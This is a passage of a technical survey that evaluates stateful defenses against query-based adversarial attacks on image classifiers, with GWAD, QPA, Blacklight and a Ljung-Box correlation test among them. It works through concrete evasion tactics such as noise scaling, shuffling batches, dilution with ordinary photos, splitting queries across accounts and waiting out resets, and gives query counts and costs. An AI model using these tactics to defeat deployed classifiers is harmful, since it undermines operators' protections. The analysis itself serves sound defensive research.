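### Changing the noise level

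OARS gets past a nearest-match defense by finding how much noise its queries need. Delta similarity ignores that quantity. If the attacker multiplies all the noise by a constant $c$, both changes become $c$ times as long, and the factor cancels:

$$\frac{(c\,\delta_1)\cdot(c\,\delta_2)}{\|c\,\delta_1\|\,\|c\,\delta_2\|}=\frac{\delta_1\cdot\delta_2}{\|\delta_1\|\,\|\delta_2\|}$$

An attacker could instead vary the noise from one query to the next. If the three noise patterns have lengths $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the cosine for independent noise is

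$$-\frac{a_2^2}{\sqrt{(a_1^2+a_2^2)(a_2^2+a_3^2)}}$$

Lengths of 1, 3 and 1 give −0.9, while lengths of 3, 1 and 3 give −0.1. Varying the lengths spreads the values out but never makes them positive, whereas roughly 10% of ordinary values on CIFAR-10 would be positive.

Park and colleagues tested this tactic by multiplying the noise by random factors of up to 3. Their detector still caught HopSkipJump, NES and Sign-Flip (another label-only attack) at least 99.2% of the time. The lack of positive values may be one reason.

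They also gave the noise a nonzero average, which makes some queries brighter or darker overall. Detection of HopSkipJump and NES stayed at 100% until this shift could reach 24% of the image's pixel range. When it could reach 30%, NES succeeded in only 10% of attempts, but HopSkipJump still succeeded in 62%. Large brightness shifts may therefore help HopSkipJump evade detection.

### From angles to an alarm

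The detector, GWAD (Gradient's Watch Adversarial Detection), makes a histogram of the last 256 values, with 200 bins that are each 0.01 wide and an extra bin for values of exactly 1. It rescales the counts and passes them to a small neural network, which classifies the sequence as ordinary or as one of six attacks.

For training, Park and colleagues ran each attack on ten images and took a total of 9,000 histograms from random points in the attacks. For the ordinary class, they drew values from normal distributions with means of 0 and −0.5 and variances close to those of ordinary images, instead of using real traffic.

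A detector trained on CIFAR-10 recognized the six attacks at least 99.4% of the time on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while protecting classifiers that were not used in its training. It also detected every query from QEBA and SurFree, two attacks that were not in its training data. On Boundary Attack, it detected 99.98% of queries, compared with 24% for Blacklight and 38% for PIHA.

The detector trained on CIFAR-10 identified the type of sequence correctly for 97% of ImageNet histograms, and one trained on ImageNet did so for 86% of CIFAR-10 histograms. The detectors erred only by mistaking one attack for another, so both still flagged every attack. This transfer between image sets is plausible because the derivations above do not depend on what the image shows.

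The table shows how often the OARS version of NES succeeded on CIFAR-10 as Park and colleagues raised the variance of the noise.

| Noise variance | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.005 | 1.5% | 21% | 0% |
| 0.010 | 94.5% | 40.4% | 0% |
| 0.050 | 97.5% | 84.5% | 0% |

GWAD's detection rate was 100% at every noise level. The OARS versions of HopSkipJump and QEBA also failed every time, while the OARS version of Square succeeded in 5% of attempts. The comparison did not include the OARS versions of Boundary Attack and SurFree.

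### An attack without noisy copies

The standard Square attack, which changes one patch at a time, does much better than its OARS version. Ali and colleagues ran it against GWAD on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with up to 8,000 rounds per image. They filled the histogram before each attack began so the defense could respond from the start.

| Values in the histogram | Largest pixel change allowed | Attack success | Queries flagged |
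|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.01 | 63.8% | 8.7% |
| 256 | 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| 16 | 0.01 | 59.0% | 42.4% |
| 16 | 0.05 | 99.5% | 36.3% |

Park and colleagues had limited the overall Euclidean size of the perturbation, whereas these tests limited the change to each pixel value. That difference does not explain the result, because with a pixel limit of 0.01, nearly all the successful images also satisfied the original limit of 10% of the image's Euclidean length.

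A shorter histogram led to many more flagged queries but hardly reduced the attacker's success. A service that only rejects flagged queries still answers more than half of the attacker's queries, which is enough for the attack to work. Banning an account at the first alarm could make the attack harder to carry out.

Ali and colleagues also found that GWAD detects Square more easily when Square changes several patches at once. OARS also changes several patches at once, which helps against Blacklight but apparently makes the attack easier for GWAD to recognize.

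This is probably because each patch has a single color, so its change has only three independent parts, one per color channel. Two random changes with so few independent parts are often far from perpendicular, especially when the patches overlap, and the first patches in these tests covered 80% of the image. The cosines would therefore be widely spread, much as they are for ordinary photographs. Adding more patches increases the number of independent parts, which makes the changes more like random noise.

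The OARS results therefore show that GWAD resists the noise-based attacks it targets, but an attacker can choose a method that doesn't use noise. The second premise, that queries depend on earlier ones even when each stays under the detection threshold, may still hold for Square, because its queries all build on the best image so far, but a histogram of angles detects only some forms of that dependence.

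### Short attacks and mixed traffic

Each value of delta similarity takes three queries, so $n$ queries produce $n-2$ values, and filling the histogram takes 258 queries. Some attacks succeed with fewer. In tests by Feng and colleagues, the OARS versions of SurFree and Square needed averages of 145 and 218 queries to beat Blacklight on CIFAR-10. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) presents a label-only attack that uses the attacker's own model to guide the search. Its success rate was about five times that of the attacks it was compared with, particularly at budgets of 100 and 250 queries. Even 250 queries produce only 248 values, too few to fill the histogram.

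GWAD's result for such an attack depends on what fills the rest of the histogram. If the rest comes from earlier ordinary queries, a 145-query attack supplies 143 of the 256 values, or 56%. A strong peak might still stand out, but SurFree's queries do not all follow the simple noise pattern. Ali and colleagues point out that the original paper does not explain how to fill the histogram when a service starts.

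An operator could use a shorter histogram. With only 16 values, from 18 queries, Park and colleagues still detected HopSkipJump 100% of the time and Sign-Flip 99.4%. The detector became worse at distinguishing between attacks, correctly identifying HopSkipJump in 92% of cases and Sign-Flip in 85%. For these two attacks, the longer histogram mainly helps to identify the method, although chance patterns in ordinary traffic are more likely to affect a shorter one.

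GWAD also requires each sequence to contain one user's queries in the order they arrived. Combining all users' queries would break up the pattern it detects. If an attacker's queries make up 1% of a service's traffic and arrive at random times, only about one in a million groups of three consecutive queries comes entirely from the attack. Blacklight can combine all users' queries because it compares images regardless of when they arrived.

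Keeping a separate histogram for each account solves this problem but lets an attacker split the queries among several accounts. The attack's pattern still appears in each account, because noisy copies of the same image give values near −0.5 even when other copies are sent from different accounts. The attacker benefits only because each sequence is shorter. To avoid filling a 16-value histogram, the attacker can send at most 17 queries per account, so a NES attack of 1,540 queries would take 91 accounts. With a 256-value histogram, it would take 6.

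An attacker with a single account can break up the sequence by alternating between images or inserting ordinary photographs. To handle alternation, Park and colleagues propose grouping similar queries into channels and calculating the angles within each one. In a preliminary test with two images, this detected the attack more than 99% of the time. The angles still don't depend on the noise level, but this version of GWAD must first recognize which queries belong together, and an attacker could prevent that by making the queries different enough to end up in separate channels.

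### Correlation in the model's answers

Lee and colleagues examine the classifier's probabilities. As an attack progresses, the working image gets closer to misclassification, so the probability of its original class tends to drift. For similar frames from a fixed camera, the probabilities should vary without a trend. The service can check for this drift even if it returns only labels to users, because it still has access to the probabilities.

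The defense first groups similar queries, using a looser definition of similarity than Blacklight does, and then tests each group's answers for correlation.

The first phase, *salted randomized quantization*, adds a secret offset, the salt, to the pixel values and rounds them down in steps of 80 brightness levels, compared with 50 in Blacklight. It then rounds a few values up at random. A value is more likely to be rounded up if the first rounding removed more from it, but on average this affects only about one value in every two segments.

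The defense then selects random segments of the rounded image. For CIFAR-10, it takes 45 segments of 20 values each and treats the query as similar if more than 33 of them match earlier ones. For ImageNet, it takes 75 segments of 50 values and requires more than 7 matches. The random rounding and selection make it harder for an attacker to avoid a match. The defense adds each similar query to a group and moves to the second phase once a group has at least 15 queries.

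### The Ljung-Box test

The second phase notes the class that the model predicted for the first query in the group. It then lists the probability of that class for every query, in order, and applies the Ljung-Box test, a standard test for correlation within a series. For $n$ probabilities, Weisstein, in *Ljung-Box Test*, gives the statistic as

$$Q=n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\hat\rho_k^2}{n-k}$$

Here $\hat\rho_k$ is the correlation between the series and a copy of itself shifted by $k$ places, and $m$ is the largest shift, or lag, that the test includes. If the probabilities are independent, $Q$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom. This distribution gives a $p$-value, the chance that independent probabilities would produce a $Q$ at least as large as the one observed. Lee and colleagues flag a group if its $p$-value is below 0.025.

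Suppose the probability falls by the same amount with each of 15 queries. The correlations at the first three lags are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.41, which give a $Q$ of about 22.4 and a $p$-value of about 0.00005. If all three correlations were only 0.1, $Q$ would be about 0.6 and the $p$-value about 0.9. Because the formula squares each correlation, the test also detects answers that regularly alternate between high and low.

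The result depends on the number of lags, which Lee and colleagues do not state. MathWorks' *Ljung-Box Q-Test* recommends about $\ln n$ lags for $n$ answers, or 3 for a group of 15. If only neighboring answers are correlated, a test of 15 answers raises an alarm only when that correlation is at least 0.52 with one lag, or 0.72 with three.

Lee and colleagues chose the cutoff by comparing 15-query sequences from the Square attack with sequences of ordinary images. With a cutoff of 0.025, they detected every attack sequence and wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary ones. They detected only 52% of the attacks at 0.01 and 17% at 0.005. The real attacks were therefore much less regular than the steadily falling series in the example, and 15 answers provided just enough evidence to detect them. An operator who wants fewer false alarms would have to wait for longer sequences.

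In the main test, Lee and colleagues hid the first 50 queries of each attack among thousands of ordinary images and camera frames. They used Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, a version of HopSkipJump that changes the image's frequency content, Square, and SimBA. SimBA changes the image one small component at a time and reads the model's probabilities. The defense caught 100% of attack queries on CIFAR-10 and 98% to 100% on ImageNet. On average, it identified attack sequences within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet.

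It therefore caught the Square attack, which GWAD mostly missed. It also needs fewer queries than a full GWAD histogram, although on ImageNet it used most of the 50 queries available in this test. None of these attackers was trying to evade it.

### When an attack's answers are independent

The attacker chooses a batch of noisy copies of the working image before using any of the answers. The noise in each copy is independent, so answers within a batch need not be correlated. Correlation appears when the attacker changes the working image between batches or runs a binary search.

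As an example of harmless but similar traffic, Lee and colleagues tested sequences of 50 copies of a single image, each with independent Gaussian noise. The defense flagged none of the 100 sequences on either image set. But these sequences closely resemble a HopSkipJump batch, which contains at least 100 noisy copies. Their delta similarity would be close to −0.5, as it is for an attack.

The defense did flag every HopSkipJump sequence in the same comparison. Each sequence consisted of the attack's first 50 queries. These include the search for a starting image and the first binary search, which takes about 18 queries on CIFAR-10. The correlation may have come mainly from those two stages. Later in the attack, a group made up of a single batch could pass the test.

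NES, which was not among the five attacks, uses batches throughout. Its paired queries, sent in their usual order, create a correlation because if adding a noise pattern raises the probability, subtracting it lowers the probability by about the same amount. Neighboring answers within a batch therefore have an average correlation of about −0.5. With 50 answers and three lags, this gives a $Q$ of at least 13 and a $p$-value of about 0.004, so the test would flag the sequence.

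The attacker can remove this correlation by sending the batch in random order. This needs no extra queries and doesn't change the gradient estimate, because the order of the terms in the sum doesn't matter. Shuffling would not evade GWAD as easily, because most of the cosines would move from −0.7071 to about −0.5, which is typical of the HopSkipJump attack.

Delta similarity is therefore most useful within batches of noisy copies, while output correlation detects progress from one step to the next, including in attacks that do not use noise, such as Square. An operator could run both, but neither team tested the combination.

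### The OARS test

Lee and colleagues tested the OARS versions of HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack against the first phase alone, using 20 images from each image set and a limit of 50,000 queries. No attack succeeded. OARS settled on about twice as much noise as it did against Blacklight. For Boundary Attack on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the noise was 8.1, compared with 4.0 against Blacklight.

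Without the random rounding, the OARS search ended at a slightly higher noise level, with a standard deviation of 8.5. Lee and colleagues explain that the randomness sometimes makes two similar queries look different, so the attacker's search stops at a noise level too low to avoid later rejections. An attacker could probably reduce this error by sending more queries at each level.

Blacklight's results in the same test raise doubts about the strength of the attacks. The table compares these results with the earlier ones from Feng and colleagues.

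| Image set | OARS attack | First phase | Blacklight, Lee and colleagues | Blacklight, Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 0% | 35% | 50% |
| ImageNet | Boundary | 0% | 55% | 38% |

Chance cannot explain the difference on CIFAR-10. If HopSkipJump succeeded 82% of the time, the probability of 20 failures in a row would be negligible. The lower query limit is also unlikely to explain it, because the successful attacks in the earlier study averaged only 1,615 and 3,302 queries.

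The attacks needed many queries even without a defense. Lee and colleagues report 20,000 to 24,000 for HopSkipJump and 30,000 to 35,000 for Boundary Attack. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, the attacks averaged about 13,200 and 6,500 queries on ImageNet, and far fewer on CIFAR-10. The newer test may have used a less effective version of the attacks or a stricter perturbation limit. In either case, the 0% success rate on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence on whether the first phase is better than Blacklight.

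The ImageNet results are more informative because the same attacks succeeded against Blacklight in 35% and 55% of attempts but never succeeded against the first phase. The sample is still small, since 20 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

Testing the first phase alone also does not reveal a weakness of the complete defense. The second phase clears groups of queries whose answers seem uncorrelated, but it never flags a query that the first phase missed, so the complete defense can be easier to evade than the first phase alone. An attacker would not need to add enough noise to make the queries look unrelated if the answers within each group passed the Ljung-Box test.

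## When ordinary use looks like an attack

The third premise, that ordinary traffic lacks the attack pattern, is easiest to meet when users send unrelated photographs. Most published false positive rates come from such traffic. Chen, Carlini and Wagner chose their threshold by streaming CIFAR-10 images in random order. Li, Shan and colleagues chose Blacklight's threshold using standard test sets, assuming that ordinary queries are rarely as similar to each other as an attacker's. That assumption can fail when images come from a fixed camera or a survey aircraft, or when thousands of people upload the same photograph.

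### Video frames

Two teams measured false alarms on sequences of similar images. Li, Zhang and colleagues used YouTube Faces, a collection of 3,425 videos of 1,595 people. They picked 100 videos at random, sent every frame as a query, and repeated the test ten times. Park and colleagues used images of heads from Hollywood films, aerial infrared images of animals and people at night in southern Africa, and street scenes filmed from a car in California. The table gives the share of images that each defense wrongly flagged.

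| Images | Blacklight | PIHA | Sequence-level defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube Faces videos | 31.68% | 23.66% | 0.23% (QPA) |
| Film heads, successive frames | 25.47% | 26.19% | 17.99% (GWAD) |
| Aerial infrared | 16.92% | not applicable | 1.29% (GWAD) |
| Driving scenes | 2.17% | 1.43% | 0% (GWAD) |
| Film heads, medium similarity | 0.71% | 2.25% | 0% (GWAD) |
| Film heads, low similarity | 2.97% | 4.55% | 0% (GWAD) |
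| ImageNet, shuffled | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.03% (GWAD) |

PIHA has no infrared result because it relies on hue, which grayscale images lack.

A nearest-match rule flags a frame whenever an earlier one is close enough, so it flags ordinary video when a shot stays still for a second. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute QPA's much lower false-positive rate partly to its feature extractor, which smooths out pixel noise. Attack queries then form one dense cluster, while changes of angle spread ordinary frames over several. But QPA takes that extractor from PIHA, which flagged 23.66% of the same footage, so most of the difference must come from how QPA uses the similarities between queries.

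Group size alone probably doesn't explain it, because one second of film has 24 frames, more than the 15 that QPA needs before it examines a group. The graph classifier may explain much of it. A video frame is usually most similar to the frame just before it, so the links between frames form a chain, whereas noisy copies of one image tend to form a star. A test on video without the classifier would settle this, but the published ablation used only ordinary image sets.

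GWAD did much worse on successive film frames, where its false positive rate was only about 30% lower than those of Blacklight and PIHA. The likely reason is that when the camera and the scene are both still, successive frames differ mainly in sensor noise or film grain, which is roughly independent from one frame to the next. The cosine between successive changes is then close to −0.5, with very little spread, as in a batch of HopSkipJump queries. A camera's noise is usually weaker than an attacker's, but GWAD can't use this difference because delta similarity ignores the strength of the noise.

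A moving car changes the whole picture between frames, which would explain the 0% on driving scenes. Park and colleagues do not report which film frames caused the alarms, so this explanation is untested. Video compression could also weaken the effect by removing some of the noise.

No one has run QPA and GWAD on the same footage. But Blacklight and PIHA each had similar rates on the face videos and the film frames, which suggests that the two collections were about equally hard for a nearest-match rule. On that evidence, QPA handles video better than GWAD.

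### Cameras and changing light

Lee and colleagues included stills from camera feeds in three of their tests. They shuffled the stills in two of them, one to choose the similarity threshold and one to measure detection among mixed traffic. Shuffling disrupts the correlation over time that the defense looks for. If the light fades during a recording, the model's answers drift with it, but shuffling the stills turns that drift into random variation, leaving no trend for the Ljung-Box test to detect. Those two tests therefore show how often the defense confuses similar backgrounds, but provide little evidence of how it performs on real video.

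The third test kept the stills in order and used 100 sequences of 50 queries for each kind of traffic. The table lists how many sequences each defense flagged, with the CIFAR-10 count first and the ImageNet count second. Lee and colleagues also tuned a version of Blacklight for accuracy on these data.

| Sequences | Blacklight | Blacklight, tuned | Two-phase defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
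| Random images | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Noisy copies of one image | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Tuning removed Blacklight's false alarms, but it then missed about half of the attacks. The two-phase defense avoided that trade-off.

The detector raised no false alarms on ordinary traffic, which is slightly surprising. When Lee and colleagues chose the cutoff for the Ljung-Box test, the test flagged 2% of ordinary sequences. At that rate, the 200 sequences of noisy copies and camera stills for each image set should have produced about four false alarms, and the chance of none is about 2%. The first phase may never have passed some of these sequences on, which would mean the second phase was tested on fewer of them than the result suggests.

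Lee and colleagues expect the model's answers to clean surveillance frames to be independent over time, but slow changes in light can make them dependent. Suppose a fixed camera is filming at dusk, and the probability of the first frame's class fluctuates from frame to frame with a standard deviation of one percentage point. With 50 frames and three lags, a steady drift of about two percentage points over the whole clip is enough for the Ljung-Box test to raise an alarm. A passing cloud, a slow zoom or a person walking towards the camera could have the same effect.

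The first premise concerns cause and effect, but the Ljung-Box test measures only correlation over time, which anything that changes slowly can produce. It is unclear whether the 100 camera sequences included any such change. They came from footage that an earlier study had used to classify "auto-regressive visual processes", in which each frame depends statistically on earlier ones, but a classifier's answers may not reflect that dependence.

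### Many uploads of one photo

Some defenses compare queries from all users, so they can also flag ordinary uploads of a popular photograph. Blacklight gives identical images the same fingerprint until the next reset, so it answers the first person who uploads a news photograph and rejects everyone who uploads the same file later that day.

QPA would link each copy to an earlier one with the maximum weight of 1. Sixteen copies uploaded by sixteen different people would form a group large enough to examine. If QPA breaks ties by choosing the first copy, the group would also be star-shaped, like an attacker's.

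Exact copies are easy to handle because the service can return its earlier answer, which tells an attacker nothing new if the model always gives the same answer to the same input. But shared photographs are often resized, cropped or recompressed, which makes the copies close but not identical. The noisy copies in Lee and colleagues' test come nearest to this case, but the changes in real copies are not random noise.

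The two pattern-based methods also give undefined results when the queried images are identical, because delta similarity and the correlation in the Ljung-Box test both divide zero by zero. An operator would need a separate rule for these cases.

### The effect of rare attacks

A false positive rate alone doesn't tell an operator how far to trust a flag. That also depends on the share of queries that come from attacks, known as the base rate. If the base rate is $\pi$, the detection rate is $\alpha^{det}$ and the false positive rate is $\alpha^{fp}$, the share of flags that are correct is

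$$\frac{\pi\,\alpha^{det}}{\pi\,\alpha^{det}+(1-\pi)\,\alpha^{fp}}$$

In the main tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, attacks made up 1% of queries, and QPA detected 96% of them with a false positive rate of 0.04%. Out of a million queries, it would flag 9,600 of the 10,000 attack queries and about 400 ordinary ones, so 96% of its flags would be correct. (The published figure is 98%, because it averages the results for each attack.)

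Li, Zhang and colleagues also ran a harder test, with four attacks at once, again as 1% of the traffic. When all four started from the same image, QPA detected 97% of attack queries with a false positive rate of 0.06%. At those rates, the formula predicts that 94% of flags should be correct, which matches what they measured.

An attack rate of 1% is high for a public service. If only one query in 100,000 belongs to an attack, a million queries contain 10 attack queries, and the same detector still produces about 400 false flags, so only about 2% of its flags are correct. The next table also shows the effect of the false positive rate that QPA has on face videos, assuming it still detects 96% of attack queries.

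| Queries that belong to attacks | Correct flags at 0.04% false positives | Correct flags at 0.23% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 96% | 81% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 71% | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 19% | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 0.4% |

If one query in 100,000 is an attack, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, roughly one-fortieth of QPA's, for half of the flags to be correct. At that rate, a test with 100,000 ordinary queries would produce about one false flag on average, so even measuring such a low rate requires a lot of recorded traffic.

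### Flagging a query and flagging a sequence

The published rates also count different things. Blacklight classifies every query, whereas the 2019 detector can raise at most one flag per 51 queries, however obvious the attack. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), which studies attacks that make a model perform a different task, notes that this kind of detector works on groups of queries rather than individual ones.

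The difference affects Li, Shan and colleagues' comparison of Blacklight with the 2019 detector. They report that the older system flagged 1.0% to 1.8% of attack queries on CIFAR-10, while Blacklight flagged 69% to nearly 100%. The older system could have flagged at most 2.0% of the queries, so its low figure does not mean that 98% of the attack went undetected.

False alarms also accumulate over a sequence. If errors are independent, a false positive rate of 0.04% per query gives a 2% chance of at least one false alarm in 50 queries and a 33% chance in 1,000. A defense that wrongly flags 2% of 50-query sequences may therefore be no worse than one that wrongly flags 0.04% of queries. For the same reason, a rate of about 6% per frame would be enough for Blacklight to flag 96 of the 100 camera sequences.

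The conversion is unreliable because real errors are not independent. GWAD classifies a histogram after each new query, but successive histograms share 255 of their 256 values, so one unusual scene can keep the alarm on for hundreds of frames. The aerial collection has about 40,000 images. If Park and colleagues used all of them, 1.29% is about 516 images, which could come from two or three incidents. The overlap also makes the perfect scores weaker evidence. A run of 10,000 shuffled images contains only 39 histograms with no values in common, too few to rule out a false alarm rate of several percent per histogram.

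QPA's errors can cluster too, because once it flags a group, it rejects every later query that joins it. Over 1,000 viewings (ten runs of 100 videos), an error rate of 0.23% could affect users very differently depending on whether QPA rejected a few frames in many viewings or nearly all the frames in two or three.

Lee and colleagues use "false positive rate" in two senses. In the test with successive stills, it is the share of ordinary sequences that the defense flagged. In the test with mixed, shuffled traffic, they define it as the share of flagged queries that were innocent, and report an average of 6% on ImageNet. That second rate depends on the mix of attack and ordinary queries, and their description of the test fits two different mixes. If one attack's 50 queries were hidden among the 7,000 ordinary images, 6% would mean the defense wrongly flagged about 3 of the ordinary images,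 or 0.05%. If all 20 attacks were in the mix at once, it would mean about 64, or 0.9%.

Testing a sequence repeatedly also lets false alarms accumulate, which an evaluation on single 50-frame clips cannot show. The two-phase defense sends a group for analysis each time the group grows, and drops the oldest query when the group gets too long. A camera that sends one frame per second produces 1,728 separate blocks of 50 frames a day. If 2% of blocks fail the test by chance, that one camera causes about 35 false alarms a day, even in steady light.

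### Choosing a response

The harm from these errors depends on what the service does after a flag. Blacklight rejects the query, which does little harm when false alarms are isolated. With QPA, one false alarm on a group could cut off a security camera until the next daily reset.

Li, Shan and colleagues also consider returning deliberately misleading answers, but object that this takes more computation and might still give an attacker valid answers. Misleading answers would be worse than rejection for an innocent user, who would get a wrong label with no sign that it was wrong.

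Banning an account on its first flag is the harshest option. Chen, Carlini and Wagner note that their false positive rate of 0.1% per query might need to be lower in practice. At that rate, a customer sending 1,800 queries per minute, the limit they cite for one commercial service, would trigger a false ban about every 33 seconds. The rate would be lower for a new account, because they measured the 0.1% against a query history that grew to the size of the whole training set.

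Slowing suspicious traffic falls between these options, although none of these studies tested it. Suppose the service answers at most 100 queries a day from a flagged group. A HopSkipJump attack that needs 13,237 queries on ImageNet would then take more than four months, if the limit stayed in place after the daily reset. Someone who uploaded a popular photograph would hardly notice. If the defense links queries into groups, the limit should apply to the whole group, because an attacker could get around a limit on each account by opening more accounts. The limited service would still be useless for a camera that sends a frame every second.

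Human reviewers could tell a car park camera from an attack, but most of the flags they checked would be false because attacks are rare. If a service received 300 million queries a day and one in 100,000 came from an attack, QPA would produce about 123,000 flags a day, of which 2,900 would be correct. At 30 seconds each, checking them would take more than 1,000 hours a day. Reviewing whole groups of queries would reduce the work, but an attacker could increase it again by sending harmless near-copies, a tactic that Lee and colleagues mention as a way to overwhelm similarity detectors.

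An operator could save review and bans for cases with more than one flag. In the example with one attack query in 100,000, a single flag is correct about 2% of the time. If a second flag were independent of the first, both together would be correct about 98% of the time. But two flags on the same camera usually have the same cause, so the second adds little. A second flag is better evidence when it comes from a different kind of signal, for example when a group's links look like an attack and its answers are also correlated. A camera at dusk could still trigger both, and the operator would need recordings of such traffic to measure how often this happens.

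## What it takes to hide a whole sequence

The fourth premise is that an attacker can't remove the pattern from a run of queries without making the attack impractical. An attacker can add noise, mix in ordinary queries, spread the attack over accounts or days, or use a method that needs very few queries. Some of these options take only a few dollars or a few days, and researchers have not measured how much money or time others take.

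### Larger steps

More noise makes an attacker's queries less alike, but it also distorts the gradient estimate. For each noise pattern $u$ of strength $\sigma$, NES estimates the slope from a pair of answers. If the probability $P$ changes smoothly,

$$\frac{P(x+\sigma u)-P(x-\sigma u)}{2\sigma}\approx\nabla P\cdot u+\frac{\sigma^2}{6}\,D^3P[u,u,u]$$

The first term is the slope the attacker wants. The second is an error that depends on the third derivative of $P$ in the direction $u$. The error is negligible where $P$ is almost a straight line across the distance the noise covers, so more noise does no harm there. Elsewhere, doubling the noise quadruples the error. Sending more queries doesn't remove this systematic error, because averaging cancels only random errors.

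Attacks can tolerate a rough estimate of the gradient, though. An attacker who moves every pixel value by the same amount needs only the signs of the gradient's entries. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which recovering the signs of only the top 20% to 30% of entries gave success rates above 70% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Using OARS on ImageNet, Feng and colleagues needed an average of 27,620 queries for each successful HopSkipJump attack on the Blacklight defense, and half of the attempts failed. Without a defense, HopSkipJump took Li, Zhang and colleagues 13,237 queries and always succeeded. Some of that difference may come from the two teams' settings.

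Against QPA, the extra queries partly undo the benefit of the noise, because each one adds to the total. The attacker gains only if similarity falls faster than the number of queries grows, or if similarity drops below the link floor. Nobody has published success rates for attacks with that much noise.

Among the pattern-based defenses, GWAD's angles don't depend on the strength of the noise, but the Ljung-Box test used by Lee and colleagues does. Noisier queries produce more scattered answers, which can hide the drift in the model's output. In the earlier example of 15 steadily falling probabilities, the test statistic was 22.4. Random scatter with as much variance as the drift would roughly halve each correlation, reducing the statistic to about 5.6 and raising the $p$-value to 0.13, well above the cutoff of 0.025. If the correlations then stayed the same, the alarm would return after about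 25 answers, so this amount of noise delays detection but doesn't prevent it.

### Dilution

An attacker can also hide attack queries among ordinary photographs. Park and colleagues tested this against GWAD with HopSkipJump, NES and Sign-OPT, another label-only attack. GWAD detected every attack when the attacker sent up to 1.5 ordinary queries per attack query. Detection fell to about 80% at a ratio of 2 and to nearly zero at a ratio of 10.

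The extra queries needed for dilution cost little. Sign-OPT needed 2,221 queries without dilution and 7,095 with 2.5 ordinary queries added per attack query. At $1.50 per thousand queries, the difference is about $7.

The order of the queries probably matters as much as the ratio. At the ratio of 10, Park and colleagues sent 10 attack queries in a row and then 100 ordinary ones. Each value of delta similarity is computed from three consecutive queries, so about 19 of the 256 values in the histogram came entirely from the attack. A test that combined several histograms might have detected this excess, but GWAD's classifier uses only one histogram at a time.

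An attacker who spaced the queries evenly could do better with fewer photographs. With one ordinary photograph between attack queries, the image changes completely and then changes back, which gives a cosine close to −1 in half of all cases and makes the attack easy to spot. With two photographs between them, no three consecutive queries contain more than one attack query, so no comparison includes two noisy copies and the histogram should look much like ordinary traffic. By this reasoning, a ratio of 2 could be enough for almost complete evasion, although detection in the published test was still about 80%.

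Park and colleagues filter out the padding first. Their *screener* shrinks each query to 32 by 32 pixels, reduces it to a black-and-white map of its edges and stores the map in 128 bytes. It then compares the map with those of the last 100 queries. GWAD calculates angles only for queries whose edges closely match an earlier query's. At the ratio of 10, the screener raised detection from nearly zero to between 99.2% and 99.95% for four attacks on two image sets.

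The attacker could respond by sending at least 100 photographs between attack queries, so that the screener no longer stores an earlier attack query to compare with the new one. A 900-query NES attack would then take about 91,000 queries and cost $91 to $136. But Park and colleagues found that detection was just as good when the screener stored 1,000 queries, which would raise the attacker's cost to between $900 and $1,350. Storing a million edge maps would take only 128 megabytes, while the padding needed to displace them would cost at least $900,000. Accidental matches are therefore more likely than storage to limit how many queries the operator can keep.

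QPA, which groups related queries before adding them up, handled even heavier dilution in its main tests, where attacks made up only 1% of the traffic.

Screening and grouping both make the defense depend on similarity again, so an attacker could combine dilution with enough noise to stop the edge maps from matching. Park and colleagues tested dilution and OARS separately, so the effect of combining them is unknown.

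### Several accounts

An attacker who splits an attack among accounts loses no information, because they can combine all the answers. Splitting the attack works only against defenses that keep a separate record for each account.

The clearest case is the 2019 detector, which bans an account after roughly 50 similar queries. Square evaded it with 2 accounts, Boundary Attack, NES and QEBA with 14 to 19, and HopSkipJump with 21. These counts follow almost directly from the length of each attack. Each count includes one account that the attacker uses, with about 50 queries, to test beforehand whether the service bans accounts and keeps their records separate.

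An operator could make accounts harder to open, for instance by checking identity documents. This would hinder an attacker who needs 21 accounts much more than one who needs two. Banning accounts after fewer queries would also help, but Feng and colleagues point out that false positives rose sharply with fewer neighbors in the detector's original tests.

A shared record of all queries deals more directly with attackers who split their queries across accounts. QPA doesn't use account names, so noisy copies of one image form the same group whether they come from twenty accounts or one. The closest test to a coordinated campaign ran four attacks at once. When the attacks targeted different images, QPA caught 94% of attack queries with a false positive rate of 0.07%, slightly worse than when they shared a target.

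GWAD's screener could in principle also group queries from different accounts, but on a busy service a queue of 100 queries might cover less than a second of traffic.

Researchers make similar arguments about language models. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents a history-based detector for attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. It argues that spreading the queries over several identities forces an attacker to send more of them. For attacks on image classifiers, using several identities increases the number of queries only if the attacker also has to make the queries less alike.

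### Waiting for the record to clear

Because QPA clears its records every 24 hours, an attacker could send queries until the first rejection, wait for the next reset and continue. Li, Zhang and colleagues estimate that this would take an average of 333 days and call it unrealistic. They get this estimate by dividing the average number of queries in a successful attack (6,721) by the average number before QPA detects an attack (about 20).

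The average of 6,721 covers six attacks on four image sets, and a few slow combinations dominate it. NES needed 49,570 queries on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and leaving out that one figure reduces the estimate to about 240 days. An attacker would also choose a fast attack, not an average one. Dividing each attack's own query count by its own detection time gives these estimates, in days:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Celebrity faces |
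|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 37 | 809 | 356 |
| HopSkipJump | 65 | 748 | 444 |
| QEBA | 136 | 820 | 219 |
| Boundary | 30 | 348 | 38 |
| Square | 22 | 19 | 34 |
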